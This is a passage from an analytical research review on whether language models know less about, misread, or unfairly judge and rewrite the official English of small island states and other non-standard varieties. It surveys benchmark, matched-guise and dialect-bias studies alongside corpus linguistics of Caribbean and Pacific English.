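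| African SIDS | Correct answers from Claude Opus 5 (%) |
|---|---|
| Seychelles | 29.4 |
| Cabo Verde | 32.5 |
| Guinea-Bissau | 33.6 |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | 36.8 |
| Comoros | 37.4 |
| Mauritius | 42.4 |

The model correctly answered 261 of 737 questions (35.4%) about these six countries, compared with 40.7% of questions about the other 48. That five-point difference fits the view that models know less about small states. Poverty does not explain all of it, since Seychelles, the richest country in Africa per head, had the second-lowest score of all 54.

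But six countries and one model are weak evidence. The model did about as badly on some large mainland countries, including Chad (28.8%) and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (31.2%). Cabo Verde, Guinea-Bissau and São Tomé and Príncipe govern in Portuguese, so a shortage of English sources may matter as much as size. The test also didn't cover the Caribbean or the Pacific, where most SIDS are.

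*WorldBench* covers nearly every country and offers mixed evidence on whether a country's size matters. Error fell only slightly as population rose (a correlation of −0.14) and more clearly as output per worker rose (−0.40), so a country's wealth may matter more than its size. But the World Bank's East Asia and Pacific region, which includes a dozen Pacific island states, was often among the regions with the highest error. The region also includes China, Japan and Australia, so the islands may well have raised its average error.

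### What changes when a model has the right document

A document can supply knowledge that a model lacks. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps. They used 600 short statements, 100 from each of six world regions. Half were true statements from news outlets, and half were false ones that the news agency AFP had debunked. Three models labelled each statement true, false or unclear, and the researchers counted "unclear" as wrong.

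The models did this under three conditions: with the statement alone, with access to Wikipedia, and with the article the statement came from. The researchers grouped North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific as the Global North, and Africa, Latin America and the Middle East as the Global South. Each cell below gives the percentage correct for the North, then for the South.

| Model | Statement alone | With Wikipedia | With the right article |
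|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.7 / 55.3 | 42.3 / 23.3 | 99.7 / 97.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0 / 77.7 | 63.0 / 34.0 | 99.0 / 98.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0 / 75.3 | 88.3 / 72.0 | 99.7 / 98.3 |

With the right article, every model scored at least 97% in every region, and the gap between North and South shrank from 14–19 points to two or less. The statements had exactly the same wording in all three conditions. If the phrasing of African statements had made them hard to understand, they should have stayed hard with the article, but most of the difficulty disappeared once the models had the information.

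However, the article usually contained the statement near the top, and AFP's articles said outright that the statement was false, so a model could often succeed by finding it and checking whether the article endorsed it. With scores this close to 100%, a modest difficulty with unfamiliar prose would not show up. The articles were also journalism, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well models read a ministry's submission.

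With access to Wikipedia, the gap widened from 14 to 29 points for Claude and from 14 to 16 for Llama, and stayed at about 19 for GPT-4o. The commercial models also became much more hesitant. GPT-4o answered "unclear" for 396 of the 600 statements, up from 184 without Wikipedia. These were 2024 models with two simple lookup functions, so the size of the gap is probably out of date. But a general encyclopedia may contain little about a local event, and even a newer model cannot look up what is missing. UN records could have the same problem, since Ziegler and colleagues argue that they over-represent rich states.

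### Predicting what people think about climate action

Policy work also requires judgements about a country that aren't recorded in any table. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, compared four models with a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries. The survey asked people whether they would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming, and how many of their compatriots they thought would. The models had to predict the average answer to the second question.

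All four models made larger errors for countries with lower national income and less internet use. Depending on the model, income per head accounted for 11% to 27% of the variation in error, and internet use for 8% to 24%. The researchers used the same template for every country, so dialect cannot explain the pattern. Most of the variation, however, was unrelated to either measure.

Missing knowledge is only one possible reason for the pattern. When the researchers gave the models a full profile of each country and then swapped the country names, average error changed by less than one percentage point. The models apparently relied on the profile rather than on what they had learned about the country. Their method of interpreting a profile may fit rich countries better.

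The experiment also shows that extra facts can make a model's estimates less accurate. Given only a country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 7.6 percentage points on average. When the researchers added how many people in that country were willing to give money themselves, its error fell to 5.4 points. Llama 4 Maverick improved by a similar amount. But GPT-4o mini's error rose from 9.0 to 13.8 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also got worse, because both relied too heavily on the added figure.

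### A test in which poorer countries came out ahead

Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, found the opposite of the usual pattern. Hung put 35,880 queries to four models with public weights (Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3), asking for figures on 18 indicators related to AI governance, such as a country's AI publications, patents or laws in a given year. Hung counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the recorded value.

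Only 27.4% of answers passed. Every model did better on the Global South than on the Global North. Mistral, the most accurate, got 44.5% right for the South and 29.7% for the North. Llama, the least accurate, got 15.9% and 11.0%. By continent, Africa scored highest at 35.1%, compared with 24.4% for Europe. Oceania scored lowest at 23.5%, but it combines Australia and New Zealand with the Pacific islands, so the result for the islands alone is unknown.

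Hung doubts that the models know more about poorer countries, and offers two explanations. One is that the 10% band favours small values, but a proportional band treats large and small values alike. If a country produced 44 publications, an answer of 40 passes because it is only 9% too low. If the true figure is 15,000, an answer of 12,000 fails because it is 20% too low, but an answer of 13,700 would also be about 9% too low and would pass. *WorldBench* also scored errors proportionally, and found that models were more accurate for richer countries.

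Small whole numbers make the test stricter in one way and easier in another. If a country published four papers, only "four" passes, because three and five are both 25% off. But small numbers are also easier to guess, especially zero. One indicator counts the AI laws that each of 124 countries passed in 2023. Most of those countries probably passed none, so a model with no information about a country could answer "zero" and usually be right. The regulation category, which contains this indicator and a yes-or-no question about national AI strategies, had the highest accuracy, at 42.2%.

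Hung's other explanation for the North's lower score is the mix of questions. The dataset has figures on computing power and model size almost only for a few rich or powerful countries, and the models got 1.8% of those questions right. This must lower the North's score, but not by much, because such questions make up only 342 of the 8,970 put to each model. Even if all 342 concerned the North, Hung's published totals imply that removing them would raise its average score from about 21% to 23%, still below the South's 32%.

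Other indicators could add to the effect. Data on security breaches and on businesses' use of data analysis come from about 35 mostly European countries, and exact percentages are hard to guess. Even after Hung's statistical model adjusts for each question's broad theme, the odds of a wrong figure are only about half as high for Africa as for Europe. But a theme can contain very different questions. "Transparency" includes publications, patents and citation rates, and countries have data for different combinations of them.

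The reversal could therefore reflect easy guesses more than knowledge. Testing this would require comparing countries on the same indicator, scoring the zeros separately, and checking whether the models beat a program that always gives the most common answer. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports another reversal that the choice of questions might explain. Two fairly small models, Velvet-14B and Apertus-8B, got 66% and 68% of its trivia questions about Africa right, but only 59% of those about Europe. Trivia writers may pick only the best-known facts about places far from home.

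### How supplying facts could settle the matter

If models do worse with island states' documents because they lack facts, giving them those facts should remove the gap in performance, and restyling the text should not. If the wording is the problem, models should still do worse with the original text even when they have every fact they need, and restyling it should help.

Evidence from giving models facts mostly favours the knowledge view. Besides the fact-checking result, Moayeri and colleagues found that giving one model internet search cut its average error from 0.42 to 0.23. The difference between the income groups with the highest and lowest error fell from 0.15 to 0.02, about what a random grouping of countries would produce.

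Böckling, Nosova and colleagues (2026) got a different result in a more recent test, *MultiGlobeQA*. They asked nine models geographical questions, such as the distance between two towns, across 201 countries and territories. Even when the researchers supplied the facts needed for each answer, every model did worse on low-income countries than on high-income ones, by 2.3 to 9.0 points. For most models, the gap was wider with the facts than without them.

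Part of this has an explanation other than bias. Without the facts, no model did better than always giving the most common answer, so there was little room for a gap. The supplied material was also typically 1.4 times as long for high-income countries, which may have made their questions easier, and the tasks required calculation more than reading. Still, the result suggests that equal access to facts may not bring equal accuracy.

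Evidence on restyling is scarcer. *INCLUDE-2.0* offers a rough parallel because it also tested its questions in English translation. Translation lowered scores for the leading commercial models, whereas it should have raised them if unfamiliar language were the main obstacle. On facts found mainly in local sources, GPT-5.5 scored 72.5% in the original languages and 63.4% in English. Many smaller models improved in English, which suggests that language was an obstacle for them. Translation can also blur local terms, so this is an imperfect test of style.

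Knowledge and wording may not be fully separable either. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that leading models have stored most rare facts but often fail to recall them, and that recall gets harder when a question is phrased differently from the training text. Hung's results also varied with phrasing, from 23.5% of figures right when the models were asked directly to 31.7% when the question invited a comparison with the regional average, although both versions were in Standard English. A restyled document might therefore help a model recall a fact it had already stored, which would look like evidence that wording had caused the error.

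To avoid this problem, researchers can put the facts in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to recall them, and vary the wording separately. With the Tuvalu plan, a researcher could give the model the original text and a restyled version, each with a note explaining what a Falekaupule is. If missing knowledge caused the mistake, the note should correct it in both. If the model still did worse with the original, the wording would be the more likely cause.

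## Third view: the harm lies in how models judge and rewrite the text

According to the third view, most of the harm to island states' writing would occur when models judge and rewrite it. A model can interpret a document correctly and still treat it unfairly. Suppose a ministry in Vanuatu applies for money to move a coastal clinic inland. A model correctly identifies the cost, the site and the number of patients, but scores the application 6 out of 10 for professionalism because the prose doesn't read like a London consultancy's. When the ministry asks the model to improve the text, it returns fluent but generic English with no trace of the ministry's own style. A test of accuracy would miss both problems because the model got every fact right.

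### The matched guise test

Researchers study such judgements with the matched guise test, which linguists developed around 1960. Listeners rated what seemed to be two speakers on traits such as intelligence, but both voices belonged to one bilingual person using two languages. The speaker and the message stayed the same, so any difference in the ratings had to come from the language.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the test for language models. They used 2,019 tweets in AAVE, each paired with a version in SAE. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the SAE version has "I am" in place of "I be". The researchers put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as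 the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. For each adjective, the researchers compared the two probabilities:

association = ln(probability after the AAVE text ÷ probability after the SAE text)

In an invented example, if a model gave "lazy" a probability of 2% after the AAVE tweet and 1% after the SAE tweet, the association would be ln(2), or 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect made no difference, and a negative score means the adjective was more strongly associated with SAE.

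The study covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-4 linked AAVE most strongly with the adjectives "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked explicitly about Black people, its top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant", so a safety check that only named the group would have missed the negative associations with AAVE.

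The researchers then asked the models to make decisions about each tweet's imagined author, based only on the tweet. The table gives the percentage of harsh decisions.

| Decision | All models, AAVE | All models, SAE | GPT-4, AAVE | GPT-4, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict of an unspecified crime | 68.7 | 62.1 | 49.8 | 35.3 |
| Choose death over life imprisonment for murder | 27.7 | 22.8 | 10.5 | 6.2 |
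| Judge the author's IQ to be low | 67.0 | 60.3 | 94.5 | 83.0 |

These tasks are artificial, and GPT-4 gave most SAE authors a low IQ as well. The pairs also aren't perfect translations. One pair in the study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), turns "finna" ("about to") into "finally". Another replaces a form of a racial slur with "guy", so a model might call the author rude because of the slur. But the researchers also tested eight features of AAVE one at a time, for example by comparing "she be drinking" with "she's usually drinking". All eight evoked the stereotypes in the older models they used for this check, so offensive words cannot explain the whole effect.

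### Better understanding without fairer judgement

Hofmann and colleagues found that models that understand AAVE better showed more prejudice overall, the opposite of what we would expect if the prejudice came from poor understanding. The larger version of RoBERTa, an early model from Facebook, predicted AAVE much better than the smaller one, with a score similar to perplexity falling from 80 to 45, but the strength of its stereotypes rose from 0.12 to 0.17. The trend was not uniform, since the largest GPT-2 was about as prejudiced as the smallest. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models helpful and polite, improved what models wrote when Black people were mentioned explicitly but had no clear effect on the hidden associations.

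The researchers also damaged the SAE tweets by randomly adding, deleting and replacing letters and words. This made them much harder for GPT-2 to predict than the AAVE tweets, with a perplexity of 882 against 339. But across the three models in this check, the damaged text evoked the stereotypes only half as strongly as AAVE did. An invented error that belongs to no dialect, "he am going", didn't evoke them at all. The models were reacting to AAVE itself, not just to text that was hard to predict.

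That finding supports the third view, but it also limits what results on AAVE can show about island states. The preprint reports the same test on two other varieties, again with older models. Appalachian English evoked the stereotypes about half as strongly as AAVE, and Indian English had no clear effect on average. The test covered only stereotypes that Americans held about African Americans in 1933, so it could have missed different prejudices about Indian writers. Still, a model that marks down AAVE won't necessarily mark down Fijian or Barbadian official English.

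### How ChatGPT replied to Jamaican and Singaporean English

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English: standard American, standard British and eight others, including those of two island states, Jamaica and Singapore. The messages were letters, texts and social media posts about everyday matters. The researchers counted ten distinctive features of each variety in the messages and in the model's replies, and noted the spelling.

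| Variety | Features in the replies, as a share of those in the messages (%) | Messages with British spelling (%) | Replies with British spelling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard British | 72 | 45 | 5 |
| Indian | 16 | 59 | 9 |
| Nigerian | 13 | 22 | 1 |
| Singaporean | 3 | 28 | 6 |
| Jamaican | 2 | 13 | 0 |

The Jamaican messages contained 51 distinctive features, and the replies contained one. Among the eight non-standard varieties, replies tended to keep more features of those from more populous places. The researchers suggest this may reflect the amount of training text, which fits Ziegler and colleagues' reasoning about training data. But GPT-3.5 was replying to the messages rather than editing them, so the table shows which English it used by default, and a person replying to a Jamaican friend might not use Jamaican grammar either.

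In a second experiment, native speakers rated replies on nine qualities. They found GPT-3.5's replies to the eight non-standard varieties 19% more stereotyping, 25% more demeaning and 15% more condescending than its replies to standard American and British English. Replies to Jamaican English were among the most demeaning and condescending. Speakers also rated the model's understanding 9% lower, so poor comprehension and poor treatment occurred together here.

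When the researchers told the models to imitate the writer's style, GPT-4's replies scored 10% higher than GPT-3.5's for understanding, but also 18% higher for stereotyping. The 18% figure covers all ten varieties of English. Stereotyping rose by 39% for the two standard varieties, American and British, and by only 14% for the other eight. The figure is therefore not evidence that GPT-4 was more biased against non-standard English, although people often cite it that way. GPT-4 treated the varieties more equally because its replies to American and British writers got worse. The result does show that a model can improve at understanding while its replies become more offensive.

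The ratings are also weaker evidence about small islands. The survey company did not operate in Jamaica or Singapore, so the raters must have lived elsewhere, mostly in Europe and North America. Not all of them were critical, and one Jamaican speaker was "kind of impressed" by how much the model understood.

### Formal writing and other standards

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested models on Wikipedia articles, which are closer to official prose than tweets or letters to friends. They took 350 articles in seven German dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, and made a standard German version of each, which a native speaker corrected. They showed ten models, among them GPT-5 Mini, a dialect passage by "Writer A" and the standard version by "Writer B", or the reverse, and asked each model to assign adjectives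 such as "scholarly" and "illiterate" to one writer or the other.

A score of 1 meant the model always followed the stereotype, 0 meant no pattern, and −1 meant it always did the opposite. All ten models showed significant bias against dialect writers. People in surveys often consider German dialect speakers friendly, but the models tended to link even "unfriendly" with dialect. When matching writers to jobs, Llama 3.1 70B consistently assigned the dialect writer to jobs that needed less education.

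The models stereotyped dialect writers even when the text had an encyclopedic subject and tone. But they had to choose between two writers for every adjective, which could turn a slight leaning into a high score. Dialect spelling also makes a German text obviously non-standard, while a Fijian ministry's English has few such markers.

*Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognise a variety of Arabic but still rank it lower. The study compared two forms of Egyptian Arabic, the prestigious dialect of Cairo and Sa'idi, which many Egyptians associate with rural poverty. The researchers took sentences from a collection of Sa'idi texts and made two new versions of each. In one, they changed usually a single feature to its Cairene equivalent, and in the other they put a meaningless form in the same place. They then checked which of the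 three versions each of five models assigned the highest probability.

Four of the five models preferred the Cairene version about 80% of the time, even though the rest of the sentence was Sa'idi. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, did so about half the time. When the Cairene version ranked first, the Sa'idi version ranked second, above the nonsense version, in around 90% of cases. The models had therefore learned that Sa'idi forms were possible, but assigned them lower probability. One of the four had received extra training on Egyptian Arabic and still preferred Cairene, so training a model on a country's language may mainly improve how it handles the capital's variety.

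However, a more probable sentence is one with a lower prediction loss, so the result that Eida and colleagues call a bias against Sa'idi measures familiarity. It doesn't show that a model rates the writer lower. The models also answered exam questions less accurately when the questions contained Sa'idi features, so the study supports the first view at least as much as the third.

A recent Dalhousie University study separates a country's standard English from its everyday speech. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they had ten models with public weights judge the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. From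 over half a million judgements, they found that models can associate different varieties with different stereotypes. Including both Nigerian varieties helps to separate prejudice about race from prejudice about prestige, which comparing only the two American varieties can't do. Jamaica also has a standard English alongside a creole, Patois, so the same design could show whether models judge both less favourably or only Patois.

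### When a model compares two texts

Most of these tests present one text at a time, but a model that shortlists job or grant applicants may receive several together. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. They asked three models to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and articulacy. The models rated the tweets separately in one condition and received both versions of a tweet together in the other.

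The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's d, which is the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the models rated tweets separately, they favored SAE on almost every trait, with a medium effect of about 0.6 to 0.7 for articulacy. The gap usually grew when the models rated the two tweets side by side, even though they could then compare the tweets and detect that both meant the same thing. The average increase for DeepSeek-V3 was 52%. Some other versions of Llama did not show a consistent increase, so this may not be true of all models.

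The researchers then tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected examples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give each AAVE tweet the rating it had given the SAE version. When the model then rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for about half the traits. In side-by-side ratings, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The improvement may not have carried over because the training used tweets rated one at a time. Telling the models to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results varied with the wording of the instruction and from one run to the next.

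Bui and colleagues and Kondapally and colleagues both found that naming the dialect in a prompt often increased the bias, whereas Hofmann and colleagues found that models are more positive about a group when a prompt names it. The results probably differ because Hofmann and colleagues named a race, while the later studies named a dialect. Developers have trained models to avoid insulting racial groups but may have paid less attention to dialects. None of these studies tested the effect of naming a country, as policy documents do.

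### Nigerian news English

The closest evidence on edited professional prose comes from Nigerian broadcasting. Educated speakers, the government and the national news media all use Nigerian English, which has its own settled vocabulary and grammar. A newsreader might report that a commissioner was "not on seat", meaning away from the office. An editor in New York would probably change that phrase, although it is ordinary professional English in Lagos. Island states have their own national standards too, so Nigerian news is a better guide to a ministry's prose than AAVE tweets are.

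Agbeleoba (2026), in *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, gave GPT-4 four text samples, each in a Standard English and a Nigerian English version. The study asked the model to rewrite the text, score its professionalism from 1 to 10, say whether its tone was positive or negative, and pick out the names of people, places and organisations.

GPT-4 consistently replaced the Nigerian features with forms from elsewhere, which Agbeleoba calls "algorithmic standardization". It also scored the Nigerian versions lower for professionalism and described local features as "informalities" or "errors". This illustrates the third view's central claim in a professional setting, because the model treated a legitimate national standard as a faulty version of another one. A writer who trusted those labels would change English that was already correct.

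GPT-4 was also less confident about the tone of the Nigerian versions and failed to recognise some names rooted in local culture. Missing a name is a failure of knowledge, as in the second view, and uncertainty about tone may come from unfamiliar wording. These difficulties could partly explain the professionalism scores, since a model may rate a text lower when it doesn't recognise what the text refers to. The study therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 marked down texts it fully understood.

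Four samples and one model, first released in 2023, are also very little evidence. Agbeleoba reports a statistically significant difference in scores, but if each version were equally likely to score lower, the Nigerian version would score lower in all four pairs one time in sixteen. Scoring the same texts repeatedly would show how consistently GPT-4 scores those four samples, but not how it treats Nigerian news in general.

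What counts as "professional" also depends on the audience. If the prompt doesn't name one, the model may judge the text as if it were for international readers, and it might score the Nigerian version higher if the prompt said the text was for a station in Abuja. Some Nigerian editors might make the same corrections, since Nigerians disagree about whether their English should set its own standard. A fair test would compare the model's scores with those of local editors.

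Other reports suggest that the problem is familiar in Nigerian newsrooms. *‘AI Sometimes Lack Cultural Reality’*, a study of journalists there, describes how they had to correct AI text that misrepresented local names, language and politics. The tools added to their workload instead of reducing it, because they had to check and rewrite the text. *Nigerian journalism at the crossroads*, a 2025 opinion article in Vanguard, warns that news that begins to sound foreign could alienate readers. Neither source measures how often models make such changes.

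### What this could mean for grants and government drafts

None of these researchers tested grant applications or government documents, so the effects on island states described here are inferred. A penalty for style would matter most in a close competition. Suppose a fund can pay for 20 of 100 proposals, and a model's scores near the cut-off are a tenth of a point apart. A half-point penalty would push a proposal near the cut-off down about five places. A proposal that would otherwise have ranked between 16th and 20th would lose its funding, but one that would have ranked fifth would still be funded.

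Ranking proposals side by side could make the penalty larger, as it did with the tweets. But real proposals differ in cost, location and expected benefit, and these differences might outweigh a small difference in style. Human reviewers have prejudices about language too, so a model could be fairer than the panel it replaces. The greater danger may be that every fund uses the same model, because an applicant treated unfairly by one fund could no longer get a fairer review from another.

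In drafting, the losses would range from trivial to serious. Changing "programme" to "program" does no real harm. Replacing "talanoa", a Pacific word for open and inclusive dialogue, with "consultation" loses an idea that Fiji brought into the UN climate talks. A model might also change a country's position by softening a complaint, for example by replacing "really unacceptable", the phrase Palau's delegate used in the High Seas Treaty talks, with "a matter of some concern". A hurried official could easily miss the change because the new sentence would sound diplomatic.

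If many delegations polish their drafts with the same few models, the published record will contain less distinctive island writing. Future models will then be trained on less of it, which could make them more likely to make the same edits.

### When officials want the international norm

Many officials ask for this kind of editing. A delegate who drafts in a second or third language may want a text that reads like other UN documents, because unusual phrasing distracts from the proposal or gives opponents something to query. Ziegler and colleagues listed help with formal UN prose as one way chatbots could benefit small delegations. From this point of view, a model that removes local wording does the same work as a good human editor in less time.

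This reply is strong where an official has asked for the edit and can check it, but weaker where the model applies American usage as the international norm. The UN uses British spelling with "-ize" endings, so a model that changes "labour" to "labor" moves a draft further from UN house style. The reply also doesn't apply to scoring, because an applicant who submits a proposal in good Nigerian or Jamaican English hasn't asked anyone to compare it with another country's standard.

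Asking a model to write in a local voice is a poor alternative. When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to imitate each writer's style, speakers rated its replies as more stereotyping and its understanding as worse. One Singaporean found the "super exaggerated Singlish" in a reply "slightly cringeworthy". An official who wants help with grammar could instead ask for a list of suggested corrections, with a reason for each, and decide which ones to accept. That takes longer than accepting a rewritten draft, which matters for a delegation of one or two people.

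## How far official island writing differs from the English models know best

The findings about dialects apply to island governments only if official island English resembles those dialects, or is unusual in some other way that models handle badly. Linguists have described standard English in some detail in the Caribbean, and in less detail in the Pacific. Their work suggests that educated islanders use very little dialect grammar in writing, and that Bahamian and Jamaican officials choose more formal words than British officials do. The clearest differences from other countries' documents are in names, subjects and rhetoric.

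### Creole in speech, standard English on paper

Most people in the English-speaking Caribbean grow up with a creole, a language that developed on plantations through contact between enslaved Africans and British settlers. English is the official language, but many children first learn it properly at school. A range of intermediate forms lies between the two. Deuber's *English in the Caribbean* gives an example, apparently from Guyana, of a sentence that changes in seven steps from "I told him" to the full creole "mi tel am". One of the forms in between is "a tel im", where the verb has lost its past tense.

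Educated speakers move along this range to suit the occasion, sometimes within a sentence. Deuber quotes a conversation from the University of the West Indies in Jamaica in which a professional said "when we talking to each other" and, moments later, "while we are speaking proper English". In Pan and colleagues' tests, leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun was among the changes that lowered accuracy most, so transcripts of talk like this might also lower a model's accuracy.

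According to Hackert, in *Standards of English in the Caribbean*, creole has had surprisingly little influence on written English. Journalists use creole mainly when they quote someone or discuss a creole word. It also has some influence that few readers would notice. In one Bahamian news report, a speaker warned that partial planning makes disasters more likely because "we could become reactive", where a British or American speaker would say "can". In Bahamian Creole, "could" is the present-tense form and "coulda" is the past. Jamaicans don't use "could" this way, because the present form in their creole is "kyan", which matches "can". Linguists have found a similar pattern with "will" and "would".

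An official in Nassau might write that "the Minister could suspend a licence", meaning that the minister has the power to do so. A model may summarise this as something that might happen. It could likewise treat "the Government would fund the clinic" as a hypothetical rather than a promise. These uses of "could" and "would" are much more common in informal speech than in print, so such misreadings are probably rare in official documents. But they would be hard to catch, since each sentence is also correct British English with a different meaning.

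### More formal than London or Washington

Much of the evidence on educated usage comes from the International Corpus of English (ICE), a family of text collections that linguists began to build around 1990. Each national collection follows the same plan, so researchers can compare Jamaican business letters with British ones. The plan calls for 500 samples of about 2,000 words, from conversations and broadcast news to business letters and student exams. The speakers and writers must be adults who have finished secondary school. Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago, the Bahamas and Fiji all have ICE projects. Jamaica's started first and has supported the most research.

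*The trappings of order* is the study that comes closest to covering government documents. It uses enlarged versions of the ICE collections of administrative writing from the Bahamas, Jamaica, Britain and the United States, and compares their vocabulary, spelling and grammar, including contractions, passives and verbs of obligation. The British writing had the most informal choice of words of the four, which contradicts a popular belief in the Caribbean that formal officialdom is a British habit.

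Caribbean newspaper writing also tends to be formal. *American influence on written Caribbean English* compares news reports from the Bahamas and from Trinidad and Tobago, in the 1960s and more recently. Caribbean journalists had adopted some American habits but kept a "distinct flavour of formality" that set them apart from both American and British journalists. The gap in contractions and passives had widened over the decades. *The English of current Caribbean newspapers* reports a preference for formal grammar in every Caribbean country it covers.

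One reason may be that people in the region judge whether English is standard mainly by its distance from creole, as several of the studies that Hackert reviews suggest. Writers who want to keep that distance may choose "persons" over "people" and "assist" over "help", even though the plainer words are standard elsewhere.

Formal Caribbean prose does differ from British and American English, but the difference may not be a disadvantage. Models did best with academic and technical styles in Truong and colleagues' tests, and formal Caribbean prose is closer to those styles than a chatty British government website is. If wording alone decided accuracy, models might handle a Jamaican ministry's text slightly more accurately than the British website's.

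It is less clear how models would judge the text. Deuber, Hackert and colleagues (2022), in *The Norm Orientation of English in the Caribbean*, examined newspapers from ten countries and found that their grammar matched neither British nor American patterns. It was closer to the grammar of Indian and Nigerian newspapers, which are also rather conservative. GPT-4 might therefore score Caribbean prose lower for professionalism, as it did Nigerian news English in Agbeleoba's small study, but there it objected to local features as "informalities". The similarity that Deuber and colleagues found is in how often writers use certain constructions, and GPT-4 is unlikely to call text informal when it has fewer contractions than a British newspaper.

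### English in Fiji and its neighbours

Most officials in the Pacific write English as a second language. In Fiji, English dominates government, the courts, education and the media, although Fijian and Hindi are also official languages, according to *Acrolectal Fiji English*, an entry in eWAVE, an online atlas of English varieties. Most people from Fiji's two largest communities learned English after another language, according to the University of Zurich's *ICE-Fiji*.

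For *South Pacific Englishes*, Biewer (2007) collected about 800,000 words from newspapers in Fiji, Samoa and the Cook Islands, including editorials and readers' letters. She counted how often writers used the present perfect ("has gone") and the simple past ("went") for the verbs "come", "go" and "see". Usage was similar in all three countries, and closer to usage in New Zealand than in Britain or the United States. A model that handles New Zealand government prose well should have no trouble with these tense choices.

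Some sentences were further from any of those standards. A writer in Samoa complained, "I frequent the tax department", and said this had been happening "since 1997". A New Zealander would write "I have been frequenting". Other writers used "have get" for "have got". Biewer suggests that these forms may come from local languages, which mark tense once in a sentence with a separate word and leave the verb unchanged. But similar sentences occur in second-language English elsewhere, so a model's training data will include the pattern. She also found unmarked forms like "have get" fairly often in interviews. The tax complaint sounds like a reader's letter, and a civil servant or editor would probably correct such a sentence in a ministry plan.

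There is little evidence from the Pacific. Biewer could not always tell whether the author of an online article was an islander, a foreign resident or a tourist. The University of Zurich team had trouble filling some of the standard ICE categories, partly because Fiji's parliament doesn't always debate in English. Research on educated writing there has also had to look for fairly subtle differences. *Educated Fiji English* is a book-length study of prepositions that compares their use in Fiji with their use in Indian, British and New Zealand writing.

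### Names, blessings and appeals

Island documents often differ from more familiar English more in vocabulary and rhetoric than in grammar. Tuvalu calls its development strategy for 2021 to 2030 "Te Kete", after a woven basket. Presidents of Kiribati have closed UN speeches with the blessing "Te Mauri, Te Raoi ao Te Tabomoa", which wishes listeners health, peace and prosperity. Place names can include letters that English lacks, such as the long vowel "ā" in Sāmoa or the consonant "ʻ" in Nukuʻalofa, Tonga's capital. A model is likely to predict such words poorly.

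Leaders also appeal to a shared fate. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, Tuvalu's prime minister, Enele Sopoaga, told other governments that "if we save Tuvalu we save the world". A year earlier, Antigua and Barbuda's representative complained at the UN's annual General Debate that the United States had ignored a trade ruling in the islands' favour. The speech, quoted in *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov, 2017), describes a nation with "no military might, no economic clout" and only its UN membership "as our shield and our voice in this body as our sword".

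That sentence is in ordinary standard English, and a speechwriter in London could have written it. The position it describes makes it recognisable. A model could easily predict the sentence and summarise it accurately, but leave out the image because it adds no fact. An Antiguan diplomat might feel the summary had lost the point of the speech.

Differences in subject are better documented than differences in style. Dutta (2025), in *Quantifying Climate Policy Action and Its Links to Development Outcomes*, used a language model to sort climate policies from around the world by theme. Small island states gave more weight to adapting to climate change and managing disasters, while richer countries concentrated on cutting emissions. "Loss and damage", the term for harm that adaptation can't prevent, was most closely linked to small islands such as Tuvalu and Seychelles.

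Dutta's model identified 97% of the texts about cutting emissions but only four of the 11 about loss and damage, a subject that matters to islands. It did worse on loss and damage mainly because it had so few examples to learn from. The texts were summaries from a law database, so the islands' own wording did not affect the result.

### What diplomats leave unsaid

A model might also misread understatement, as the High Seas Treaty bot did when it repeated the upbeat tone of the UN record. Diplomats rank near-synonyms by strength, so a resolution that "deplores" an action is milder than one that "condemns" it. The UN General Assembly has decided that "takes note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval.

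At the 2018 climate talks in Poland, the Maldives, speaking for the Alliance of Small Island States, wanted governments to "welcome" a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming. Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. A summary that treated the two verbs as interchangeable would hide the disagreement.

This polite style is standard in international diplomacy, and Norwegian and Japanese delegates use it too, so it can't explain why a model would do worse with island states' text in particular. A model that reads polite wording literally may still misrepresent the less powerful side in a negotiation more often, if that side has more complaints to put politely.

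### Templates, editors and consultants

There are good reasons to think that official island documents differ little in style from official documents elsewhere. Drafters copy the structure of earlier documents, lawyers and editors remove anything unusual, and UN bodies advise on what to include. Joint statements pass through several governments, which makes any one country's writing habits less noticeable.

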